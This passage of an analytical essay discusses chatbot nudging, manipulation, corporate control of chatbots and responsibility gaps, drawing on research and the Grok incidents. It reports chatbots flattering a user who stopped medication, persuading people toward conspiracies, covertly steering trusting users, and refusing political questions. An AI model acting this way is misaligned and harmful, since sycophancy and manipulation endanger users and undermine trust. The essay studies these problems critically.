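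Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, adds that choice engines can improve people's decisions while respecting their autonomy and dignity. Dana would probably have welcomed one, since it could have asked about her headaches and warned her about the weight of the $230 pair. But this assumes that whoever runs the engine knows what is good for her and wants to help her get it.

### Who decides what is good for the user

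Where a planner can't measure people's welfare directly, Thaler and Sunstein suggest doing what most people would choose if asked, making everyone choose explicitly, or picking the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. They concede that what the majority chooses may depend on the default. Counting opt-outs seems even less reliable. Thaler and Sunstein attribute the power of defaults partly to inertia, which also keeps people paying for subscriptions they never use. If the shop added a $9 monthly warranty to every order, it could cite the low cancellation rate as proof that customers liked it.

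Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, makes a more general objection. Choice engines steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias, so whoever designs the engine first has to decide what counts as a bias. If a person eats sensibly all day and badly at ten at night, the designer has to decide whether to treat that as a loss of control or as enjoying the evening. After years of following the engine's advice, the person may have come to want whatever it recommends, which would leave no independent preference to check the advice against.

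Sunstein acknowledges part of this difficulty. He writes that neglecting one's own future is a mistake only if the person who will retire in thirty years is the same person who is spending the money now. He accepts that they are the same, but recognises that this is a philosophical judgement. A chatbot that treats a small pension as a mistake applies the same judgement on its user's behalf.

The Cosmos Institute also draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought that people's powers of judgement improve only with use. People who leave every important decision to an engine would keep the right to opt out but lose the skill to use it well. The essay cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams they took without it. But those students were practising in order to learn, and few people need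 to become good at choosing headphones. The objection is more serious for careers and medical treatment, where people have to live with the result and may later need to revise the decision themselves.

The company behind a commercial chatbot usually decides what counts as success. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) examines software whose reward depends on what its user does, such as clicking on a recommendation. Engineers may describe the software's goal as relevance to the user or as more clicks. The technical literature often treats these goals as the same, but they can differ. If a company trains an exercise-coaching chatbot on how often people open the app, the chatbot will get good at making people open the app, whether or not they exercise.

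Sunstein also warns that the people who build choice engines may be self-interested or malevolent, and that the engines may themselves be biased. When he asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a guide to manipulating consumers into buying an expensive car, it listed ten techniques, including showing buyers luxury models first so that the target price would seem reasonable, and quoting the monthly payment instead of the total. He therefore wants legal safeguards, including limits on hidden fees and on options that are clearly worse than the alternatives.

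### Three conditions for an acceptable nudge

Most scholars accept some nudges and reject others. Kiener's *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (2021) says their debate has converged on three conditions: a nudge should be easy to resist, transparent and compatible with the person's reasoning. Suppose a bank's chatbot writes to a customer on payday that it will move $100 into savings unless the customer says no.

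Kiener distinguishes two ways in which a nudge can be easy to resist. The first is that it puts so little pressure on people that refusing takes no special effort. The payday message passes this test if a simple "no" ends the matter, but not if the chatbot asks for a reason every time and sounds disappointed. The second is that people need no psychological expertise to resist it. The message fails this test if the software has learned that the customer agrees to almost anything late at night and sends it then, because the customer would need to know a good deal about both the software and themselves to see what was going on.

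Transparency could mean openness about each nudge, about the general practice of nudging, or about the intention behind it. A bank can easily announce that its chatbot encourages saving and that the bank profits from deposits, but explaining why one customer got a particular message at a particular hour would be much harder. Lara (2021) argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI assistants make transparency impossible, because complex machine-learning algorithms choose how to influence each user. That seems too strong, since a bank could write a few messages and send the same ones to everybody, though it would then lose the personal tailoring that made choice engines attractive.

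Most of the scholars Kiener discusses judge a person's reasoning by whether they decided in a reasonably reliable way, not by whether the decision was right. Lara separates nudges that make people reflect from nudges that trigger mental shortcuts. A savings chatbot that suggests waiting a day before a large purchase makes people reflect, as does an exercise coach that reminds a user how much better they said they slept after walking. If the coach instead warns that their 30-day streak ends at midnight, it relies on the user's dislike of losing something, even though the streak has no value apart from the exercise. The warning may well get them to exercise, but it still fails the reasoning condition.

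Kiener doubts that the usual versions of these conditions can settle whether a patient's consent to treatment is voluntary. In one of his cases, Betty refuses surgery for early cervical cancer, partly because she is prejudiced against her black doctor. The medical team sends a white nurse from her religious community, whom she trusts blindly, to tell her only that she should take the evidence seriously. The plan exploits her bias in a way she can neither notice nor resist. But she then weighs the evidence herself and agrees to the surgery because of it, so Kiener counts her consent as voluntary.

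In another case, a researcher surprises a man on live television and asks him to join a clinical trial. The man sees what the researcher is doing and agrees with the audience watching. Kiener uses the case to suggest that a nudge could meet all three conditions and still undermine consent. An exercise app that told a user's friends about every missed run would put similar pressure on the user, even if it did so openly. Kiener proposes asking instead whether one could justify the nudge to the person it influences. This question is less precise, but it is useful to put to a company. A bank could probably justify the payday message to its customer but would have trouble justifying the late-night version.

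### How well nudges and chatbots work

The welfare argument also depends on whether steering changes what people do. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium. But journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, which inflates such averages. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maximilian Maier, František Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this bias and found an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

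Although the average effect was near zero, Maier and Bartoš's group also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well while many do nothing. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided most of the publication problem by collecting all the trials run by two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in published academic studies. That gain may be worthwhile for a cheap letter from a government agency, but it is much smaller than one would expect from the savings examples.

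These studies mostly concern letters, labels and defaults, and a conversation may work differently. Somebody has to choose the order of a list, but in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the order had little effect. The large effect came from persuasion that the chatbot could have left out, so the argument that steering is unavoidable is weakest for the kind of influence that had the most effect.

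The best evidence that such conversations can benefit people comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory and responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked with it about something unrelated. Among people who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

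In a follow-up with 955 people, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Esther Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that the effect came from the arguments rather than from any special trust in machines. If so, the conversations were closer to rational persuasion than to nudging. The experiments support the claim that a chatbot with an aim of its own can benefit people, but they don't show that it is acceptable for the chatbot to use shortcuts.

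The same method can also do harm. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against theories that participants were unsure about. The model increased belief in the theories about as effectively as it reduced it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, so requiring chatbots to be honest may protect users better than forbidding them to persuade.

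Some evidence also comes from health care. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Michael Heinz, Daniel Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to either use a therapy chatbot or join a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points among chatbot users with depression and by 2.6 points among similar people on the waiting list. Some of that difference may come from the attention and hope that any new treatment brings. The participants had also signed up for treatment, so the trial provides little evidence about a chatbot that decides by itself what its user ought to improve.

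### A defender's case for a right against manipulation

Sunstein defends nudges, but in *Manipulation* (2025) he argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated. He thinks manipulation is only presumptively wrong, and allows that someone might rightly manipulate a spouse to reduce a serious risk to the spouse's health. He is more cautious about a legal right, because a law against manipulation in general could be too vague and forbid too much. He would have the law start with the worst practices, especially hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. He regards these as a form of theft.

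In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), Sunstein compared the idea to the right to privacy, which was new around 1900 and became specific only gradually. The interviewer, economist Tyler Cowen, objected that hiding a term from a buyer is already fraud. Sunstein replied that it may not be if the term is there but hard to find. He thinks someone who has unknowingly agreed to pay every month should be able to get out of the arrangement.

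Automatic enrolment is also Thaler and Sunstein's favourite example of a good nudge. Sunstein can consistently praise it in a retirement plan and condemn it in a useless subscription, because he judges a default by how it affects the person and whether they can easily notice it and opt out. A legal right with the initial scope he suggests would help Dana if the assistant had signed her up for the $9 warranty through a term hidden behind a link. It would probably not cover the remark about serious careers, since she knew what she was buying and what it cost.

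## The view that the main problem is who controls the chatbot

Some philosophers and lawyers think the main problem with chatbots is that the firm running one can steer all of its users at once, and that people who judge conversations one at a time will miss this. Suppose an inspector reads Dana's conversation with the shop's assistant and finds nothing wrong, because the assistant described all three pairs accurately and never mentioned her career. The firm that runs the assistant can still add a line to the system prompt tonight and steer the customers of every shop it serves tomorrow.

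An influence too weak to matter in any one conversation can still matter a great deal overall. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, imagines an evenly divided electorate and someone who can influence each voter by a fraction of a per cent. If ten million people vote and a chatbot moves 0.2% of them from one candidate to the other, the second candidate wins by 40,000 votes. The transcripts might contain nothing worse than a slightly warm description of that candidate.

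Lazar measures power over people by its degree (how strongly it affects them), its scope (how much of their lives it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one party has power over). A good salesman may influence Dana more than the assistant does, but only about headphones and only while she is in his shop. A general chatbot can advise her about headphones, her rent, a rash and an election, and the company behind it may also advise hundreds of millions of other people.

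### Nudges that adjust themselves

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" before chatbots were common, with search engines and social networks in mind. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with the directions in Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either, but the hump slows ambulances along with all other vehicles, while Google Maps works out a new route after a missed turn, using the driver's position and live traffic.

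Yeung describes three kinds of feedback that keep a hypernudge up to date. The software responds to what the individual does. It also sends data about them back to the designer, who can reuse it for other purposes, and it adjusts to trends across the whole population. If Dana objects to the price and the assistant answers with the cost per train journey, the firm can record that she is careful with money and use that when she asks about a warranty in March. It can also compare thousands of conversations, find that quoting the price per journey persuades most commuters, and have the assistant open with it. But a chatbot adjusts to other customers' responses only if the company keeps their conversations and uses the results to revise the prompt or train the model.

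Yeung is troubled largely by scale. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people. Facebook once altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in the feeds affected what people posted, and critics objected that it hadn't told the users. Yeung doubts that asking each user for consent would make such techniques legitimate. Dana can agree to personalisation for herself, but that gives her no say in what the company tells everyone else.

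### Power that nobody has to use

Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party, holds that power can make people unfree even when nobody uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, these slaves would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to keep the master in a good mood would become freer still. Republicans reject both conclusions because the master could start whipping the slaves at any time. They call this exposure to unchecked power "domination".

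In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies this idea to advertising and social media algorithms. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's test, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. People may adapt to such power before anyone uses it. In Hamilton's example, a man shopping for an engagement ring browses in private mode so that targeted advertisements on other devices don't spoil the surprise.

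A chatbot company can interfere in Dana's choices. Pettit counts both removing and hiding an option as interference, and an assistant can hide the $120 pair by leaving it out. The company may not be able to do this with impunity, since consumer law forbids some deception and Dana can shop elsewhere. The company's own rules offer little protection. On one account in the encyclopedia, power stops being arbitrary when effective, publicly known rules reliably control it. On another, it stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it control it. OpenAI publishes rules for its models, but it can rewrite them, and its users don't control them. A diet app that nags a user at the user's request is different if the user can call it off.

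One could object that software has no will of its own and so can't be anyone's master. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue on similar grounds that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because it would remove officials' moods and prejudices from decisions. They add that this works only if the algorithm doesn't simply carry out its makers' will. A chatbot fails this condition when it follows a hidden instruction that its makers put in the system prompt.

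Other critics say "domination" is just an obscure name for the risk of interference. If they are right, a company with a good record and no reason to change does little wrong by having the power to interfere. Republicans answer that a kind master still dominates, and that the remedy is to reduce his power rather than improve his character. The two sides may disagree little in practice, because companies can change. Lazar points out that Twitter's intentions could change with its ownership in 2022, so even someone who cares only about risk has to consider what the next owner might do.

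Lazar also argues that, even for a good purpose, power over people is justified only if the right people hold it and use it through fair procedures. Those affected must be able to understand decisions, challenge them and remove anyone who persistently abuses the position. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google decided how contact-tracing apps on their phones would balance privacy against public health. Lazar thinks that even if they struck the right balance, the decision belonged to democratic health authorities. By the same reasoning, a company whose chatbot answered every election question accurately could still lack the authority to decide what voters hear.

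### Why trust makes users easier to exploit

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes what this power can do to a user who trusts a chatbot. The dilemma arises when a chatbot seems supportive but serves goals that don't match the user's own. People tell a friend things they would keep from a salesman, and they are less likely to check a friend's advice, so a company can use such a chatbot to exploit both their openness and their trust.

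Erickson names covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance as the resulting harms. If Dana mentions that she sleeps badly, the chatbot might recommend a sponsor's mattress as if it were a friendly tip, or praise a candidate's health policy. It might urge her to keep talking past midnight, or the company might sell that information to an insurer.

Dana could look for signs of an ulterior motive in a person. *AI and My Values* (2026) points out that with a chatbot she sees only text on a screen, while its objectives come from its training. Participants in that study who could see the chatbot's reasoning still couldn't tell whether its explanations served them or a hidden aim. A friend would also have something to lose by betraying her, whereas the company behind a chatbot risks its reputation only if somebody finds out.

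The company has several other advantages over Dana. It may hold years of her chats and purchases, it can test two wordings on a million people each and keep the one that sells more, and it can change the chatbot's behaviour overnight. She usually can't read the system prompt or see what the chatbot tells other customers, and after an update she may be unable to ask the old version the same question.

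A single user can miss differences in how a chatbot responds to people with other political views. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) covers 7,500 conversations between six AI systems and scripted users who differed only in their political identity. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user's views, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time but almost never answered anyone else. Timoneda calls such patterns policies, but the term also covers behavior that emerges in training, so an odd pattern doesn't prove that anyone at the company chose it.

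### How an employee and an owner changed Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers people on his social network X. In May 2025 Grok began replying to innocuous questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* quotes xAI as saying that someone had changed the system prompt at about 3:15 one morning to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). If that account is accurate, one employee briefly had the power that republican political theorists worry about.

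Later changes followed complaints from Musk. In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. He promised to fix it, and in early July xAI told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it was given the May prompt, but with the July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

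Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation also moved towards Musk's opinions. WUSF (2025) reported that the answer had been misinformation and disinformation. After Musk said he would "fix that by morning", it became low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his.

The reporters asked the same questions under different prompts, so the prompts probably caused most of the differences in the answers. A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers. It is less certain how far Musk personally directed the changes, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, wrote at the time that it was unclear whether he was behind them.

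xAI did not have precise control either. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as finding that more than half of the answers had moved right by July 11, but that about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues. After the "politically incorrect" instruction, Grok also praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI withdrew the instruction. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". An owner who can change everyone's answers overnight but can't predict the result has less control than a propagandist would want, though this does not make users safer.

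A change to a chatbot can also be hard to see from outside. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with the later Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. Its average position had not shifted, so an audit that measured only the average would have missed the change.

xAI also runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its language model writes. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) notes that Wikipedia articles with more revisions tend to show less bias, which suggests that editors correct one another. A language model replaces that crowd with a single author, whose political leaning a company can shift by further training.

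### Limits that a state imposes

A government can restrict what chatbots say at every company under its authority. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, systematically misrepresents the status of Taiwan and the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, note that Chinese models must follow Communist Party rules. A user who dislikes Grok's politics can try another American chatbot, but a user in China who switches to another Chinese one will face the same restrictions.

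It is often harder to say whether a state is responsible. Timoneda cites a study by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. The difference could reflect political pressure, the company's caution, or an accident of training.

### Agents that buy things and send messages

A personal agent can carry out a choice as well as advise on it. "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Dots compete with Meta's Muse. "Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy" (CNA, October 2026) reports that, according to Meta's chief executive, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

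If Dana tells such an agent to buy her good headphones for under $250, it can choose the shop, the pair and the delivery without showing her the alternatives. A company that wants to favour a $230 pair no longer has to persuade her to choose it. If the agent also handles her email, the company can influence which messages she notices and how her replies sound.

Kapoor and colleagues use "platform agents" for agents that a company controls and designs to serve its own interests. They expect these agents to favour the company's own products or those of sellers who pay, and to give users fewer chances to check for themselves. An agent that has learned Dana's habits over several years will serve her much better than a new one, which makes it harder for her to switch. They based this forecast on companies' incentives before Dots and Muse appeared, so it isn't evidence that either product behaves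 this way.

Their alternative is the "agent advocate", which acts only for its user and might run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. It could compare sellers across several platforms and block attempts to track the user. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the technical problem of keeping an agent loyal to its user, and that a company that starts out building advocates may later give in to the same commercial pressures as its rivals.

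### Whether users can simply leave

Some republicans think a well-ordered market can reduce domination. An employer has less power over a worker who can easily find another job, and a Grok user who disliked the July answers could have opened ChatGPT within a minute. If enough users would do that, the company can't change its answers with impunity.

This is a good reply when users notice the change and dislike it. The May incident was obvious, but a user whose chatbot now describes one party slightly more warmly has nothing to compare it with. Some users may also like the slant. The Decoder describes Grok's public answers as tailored to its audience on X, and competition for such an audience could produce several partisan chatbots instead of an honest one.

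Open-weight models offer a more complete escape, because their developers publish the trained model for others to run, and nobody can secretly alter a copy on Dana's own computer. But most people won't run one, and Kapoor and colleagues expect that running a capable agent at home will remain impractical for some time. Many leading open models also come from China or from the platform companies themselves, whose licences may forbid competing uses. A copy keeps any slant the model acquired in training unless somebody removes it. People have so far managed to get around the censorship in Chinese models, though Kapoor and colleagues warn that this may not last.

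Chatbots also give expert advice to people who had none. Lazar thinks language models could greatly empower people who can't afford professionals, if the models prove reliable enough. Freedom from domination is one good among others, and a tenant with an eviction letter and no lawyer may be far better off with a chatbot that some company could misuse than with no help at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about children, who benefit greatly from their parents' care even though their parents have power over them.

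The tenant is still in a more precarious position than a landlord who can check the chatbot's answer with a solicitor. Republicans have the same worry about poor people who depend on charity, and some of them conclude that the state should guarantee basic necessities. Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to fund public AI models and affordable computing power, which would give the tenant somewhere else to ask. But a government can slant its chatbot's answers too, so a public model would also need independent oversight.

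### Publishing prompts, moving data and a duty of loyalty

xAI's system prompts have been public since the May incident. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that they had appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publication makes it easier to work out why a chatbot has changed. In July Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed Grok's shift to a new instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

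It did not stop xAI from making the change. A published prompt also doesn't show how a chatbot was trained or whether filters block questions or alter answers, and Timoneda notes that outsiders usually can't tell which of these produced a given reply. Regular audits with scripted users would catch more, especially if auditors could also query older versions.

Data portability would let Dana take her history to a competitor. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to explore applying existing portability rules to agents from the start, and suggest that regulators could stop platforms from blocking agents made by others. These measures would make leaving easier, though an exported chat history may not include everything the old agent had inferred about her. Moving her history would also give a second company an intimate record of her, and she would have no more control over that company than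 over the first.

A duty of loyalty would limit how a chatbot company may use its power over a user while she stays with it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes holding these companies to a fiduciary duty, the obligation that doctors, lawyers and investment advisers have to act in their clients' interests. The companies would have to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest and could not use private information to harm the user. For example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding when someone asked about small-business loans.

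One objection is that a chatbot is a tool, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that the duty can fall on the companies, which take it on by designing chatbots to behave like personal advisers. This argument is strongest for general chatbots and personal agents. A shop could argue that its chatbot is a sales clerk, and most people don't expect a clerk to put their interests before the shop's. Another objection is that a loyal chatbot might become overbearing and, for example, refuse to recommend a vape. Erickson thinks it should warn the user and then answer, but admits that it is hard to say which harms it should prevent.

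The duty fits Dana's purchase much better than it fits politics. If the assistant counted as her adviser, the hidden line about the $230 pair would be a plain conflict of interest, and a court could order the company to pay. A loyal answer to a question about political violence is much harder to define, because users disagree about politics and loyalty to each of them could mean telling each what they want to hear. Erickson suggests that Grok could remind people who ask about Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral about its owner. The reminder might lead them to check the answer elsewhere, but it would not limit what Musk could have Grok tell them.

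## Whether anyone is to blame when a chatbot or automated system does harm

Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 after xAI told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, though nobody at the company seems to have wanted that result. One view is that nobody is to blame, because nobody chose the words. Another is that a company that gives a chatbot such an instruction should expect results like this, and is to blame when they happen. Philosophers have argued over these two positions for twenty years, at first mostly about robots, cars and weapons.

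Personal advice raises the same problem. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote a short conversation, based on a real incident, in which a user tells a chatbot they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path. The chatbot replies, "I'm so proud of you." Suppose Omar gets this reply from a wellness app, stays off his medication and ends up in hospital a month later. Neither the developer's engineers nor anyone at the company that runs the app wrote that reply.

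### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. An instruction manual divides responsibility in the same way, by telling the operator what the machine will do and so giving the operator control over it.

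A machine that learns while in use upsets this division. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. The general argument goes like this:

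1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control over, or foresight of, a particular output of a system that learns.
3. The system itself cannot be to blame.
4. Some of these outputs do harm for which somebody ought to be to blame.
5. Therefore, some harms call for blame although nobody is to blame for them.

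The idea that blame requires control is much older than AI. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, illustrate it with a driver whose car loses a wheel. If she drives carefully, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the problem, she isn't to blame for the damage. Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap.

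Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this the culpability gap, one of four they distinguish. A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis, and the wellness company's staff may be unable to tell Omar why the chatbot praised him. If a public health service ran the app and couldn't explain the reply to citizens, that would be a public accountability gap, which also affects automated decisions about welfare benefits.

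The active responsibility gap exists before anyone comes to harm, when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effect on people's well-being is not her job. Better tools for explaining a model's output might help the staff answer Omar, but they wouldn't change this manager's mind.

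### Whether releasing the system is enough for blame

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that people can be responsible for a harm even if they had no control at the moment it occurred. Suppose a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive, even though he couldn't control the car during the seizure. An army officer who gives a child soldier a weapon is likewise responsible if the child kills civilians. On this view, people are responsible if they helped to cause a harm, made their own decision to act, and knew or should have known what might follow.

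They also don't need to foresee the exact event. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, but not which ones. Similarly, if one conversation in a million with Omar's chatbot goes like his, and the chatbot holds a hundred million conversations a day, about a hundred people will get such a reply tomorrow. A developer who knows the rate knows this, but not who those people will be.

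Harms also become easier to foresee with experience. Since OpenAI's failed update of April 2025, any developer should know that training on users' approval can make a chatbot sycophantic. A company that runs a wellness app should expect its users to mention medication. The shop that sells headphones to Dana would have a better excuse if its assistant congratulated a customer on stopping his medication, at least until the shop received its first complaint.

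Chatbot developers also have more control than the manufacturer of Matthias's lift, because the lift rewrote its own rules while in use. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) explain in *Irresponsible Counselors* that a language model's reply depends on fixed parameters, the text it receives and chance, while any memory of earlier chats comes from software the company adds. The developer can therefore test the same model Omar will use, though not every conversation he might have with it. The developer can also withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did.

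Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the conditions of control and knowledge a "red herring". They cite evidence from cognitive science that people face very similar limits in knowing and controlling their own actions. If that is right, applying these conditions strictly would also excuse much ordinary human wrongdoing.

Matthias anticipated part of this reply. In a footnote, he accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but calls this "a different point". He is right that releasing a chatbot carelessly is different from putting Omar in hospital. If two developers are equally careless and only one of them hurts anybody, that developer doesn't obviously deserve more blame. But most people would blame the driver with epilepsy for the cyclist's injury as well as for setting off, and Matthias would have to explain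 why a careless developer should be treated more leniently.

The developer may not have been careless, though. Suppose it tested thousands of conversations about medication and fixed every fault it found, but missed one that Omar's unusual phrasing triggered. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such cases with a bridge that collapses although its builders took all reasonable precautions. On their view, nobody is to blame, and people accept this as long as the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. Engineers have standards for the load a bridge must bear, but no comparable standard limits how often a chatbot may encourage someone to stop treatment.

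The two sides disagree less than it first appears. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the idea that lack of control creates a responsibility gap, but accepts that one may exist where nobody could have foreseen the harm. Both sides can therefore agree that a careful developer is not to blame for an unforeseeable reply. They disagree about how often developers can honestly say that they were careful and the reply was unforeseeable.

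Attaching duties to roles would make that easier to judge. A driver who runs a red light can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. Similarly, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that developers of autonomous systems must think harder than other designers about possible harms, precisely because the systems are hard to predict. In Omar's case, the developer would have to test for flattery, a known fault, and the company behind the app would have to test the chatbot with the kinds of people likely to use it.

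*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* similarly proposes assigning responsibility for medical AI to people who helped design it or who use it. This can make someone answerable without making them guilty. If a director at the wellness company had agreed in advance to answer for the chatbot, she would owe Omar an explanation and a remedy even if she had taken every precaution. That would help with the accountability gaps, but there would still be nobody to blame if nobody was careless.

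### Whether somebody has to be to blame

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If people can trace responsibility for the harm to a person, they can blame that person, so there is no gap. If they can't, and machines aren't fit to be blamed either, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit, and there is still no gap.

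Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility might suit some machines. Christian List compares certain AI systems to organisations, which people already treat as responsible. But a company has money, staff and a reputation to lose, and fear of losing them may change what it does next. Blaming Omar's chatbot would have no such effect. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that it makes sense to blame only those whom other people's reactions can affect, physically or mentally. It says that machines don't meet this condition at present, but doesn't rule out that they may one day.

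Tigard's dilemma is convincing about anger. If everyone took proper care, Omar has no good reason to resent any of them. But blame also serves other purposes, and these could still go unfulfilled. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that when people can always escape blame, they have less reason to be careful and victims are less likely to be compensated.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that society can often achieve what blame is meant to achieve without blaming anyone. A programmer can correct the fault, and a funeral can honour a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon even if nobody is punished for the death. Likewise, the wellness company could repair the chatbot, apologise to Omar and pay his hospital bill. But a company that expects no blame may do none of these things unless the law requires it.

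*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are good, particularly where people would otherwise have to make tragic choices. This is easier to accept when a doctor has two dying patients and one bed. Omar's case involved no such choice, because the chatbot could have urged him to talk to his doctor.

Kneer and Christen tested whether people judge a wrong more leniently when a machine commits it. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story about a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was human for some participants and an AI system for others, and both groups rated the bombing about equally wrong. A war crime is very different from bad advice, but the result suggests that people may want to blame someone even when no human committed the act. Kneer and Christen warn that this can lead people to blame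 someone who took every precaution. Other studies have found that people readily blame robots, which could let a guilty human avoid responsibility.

### Too many people to blame, or the wrong one

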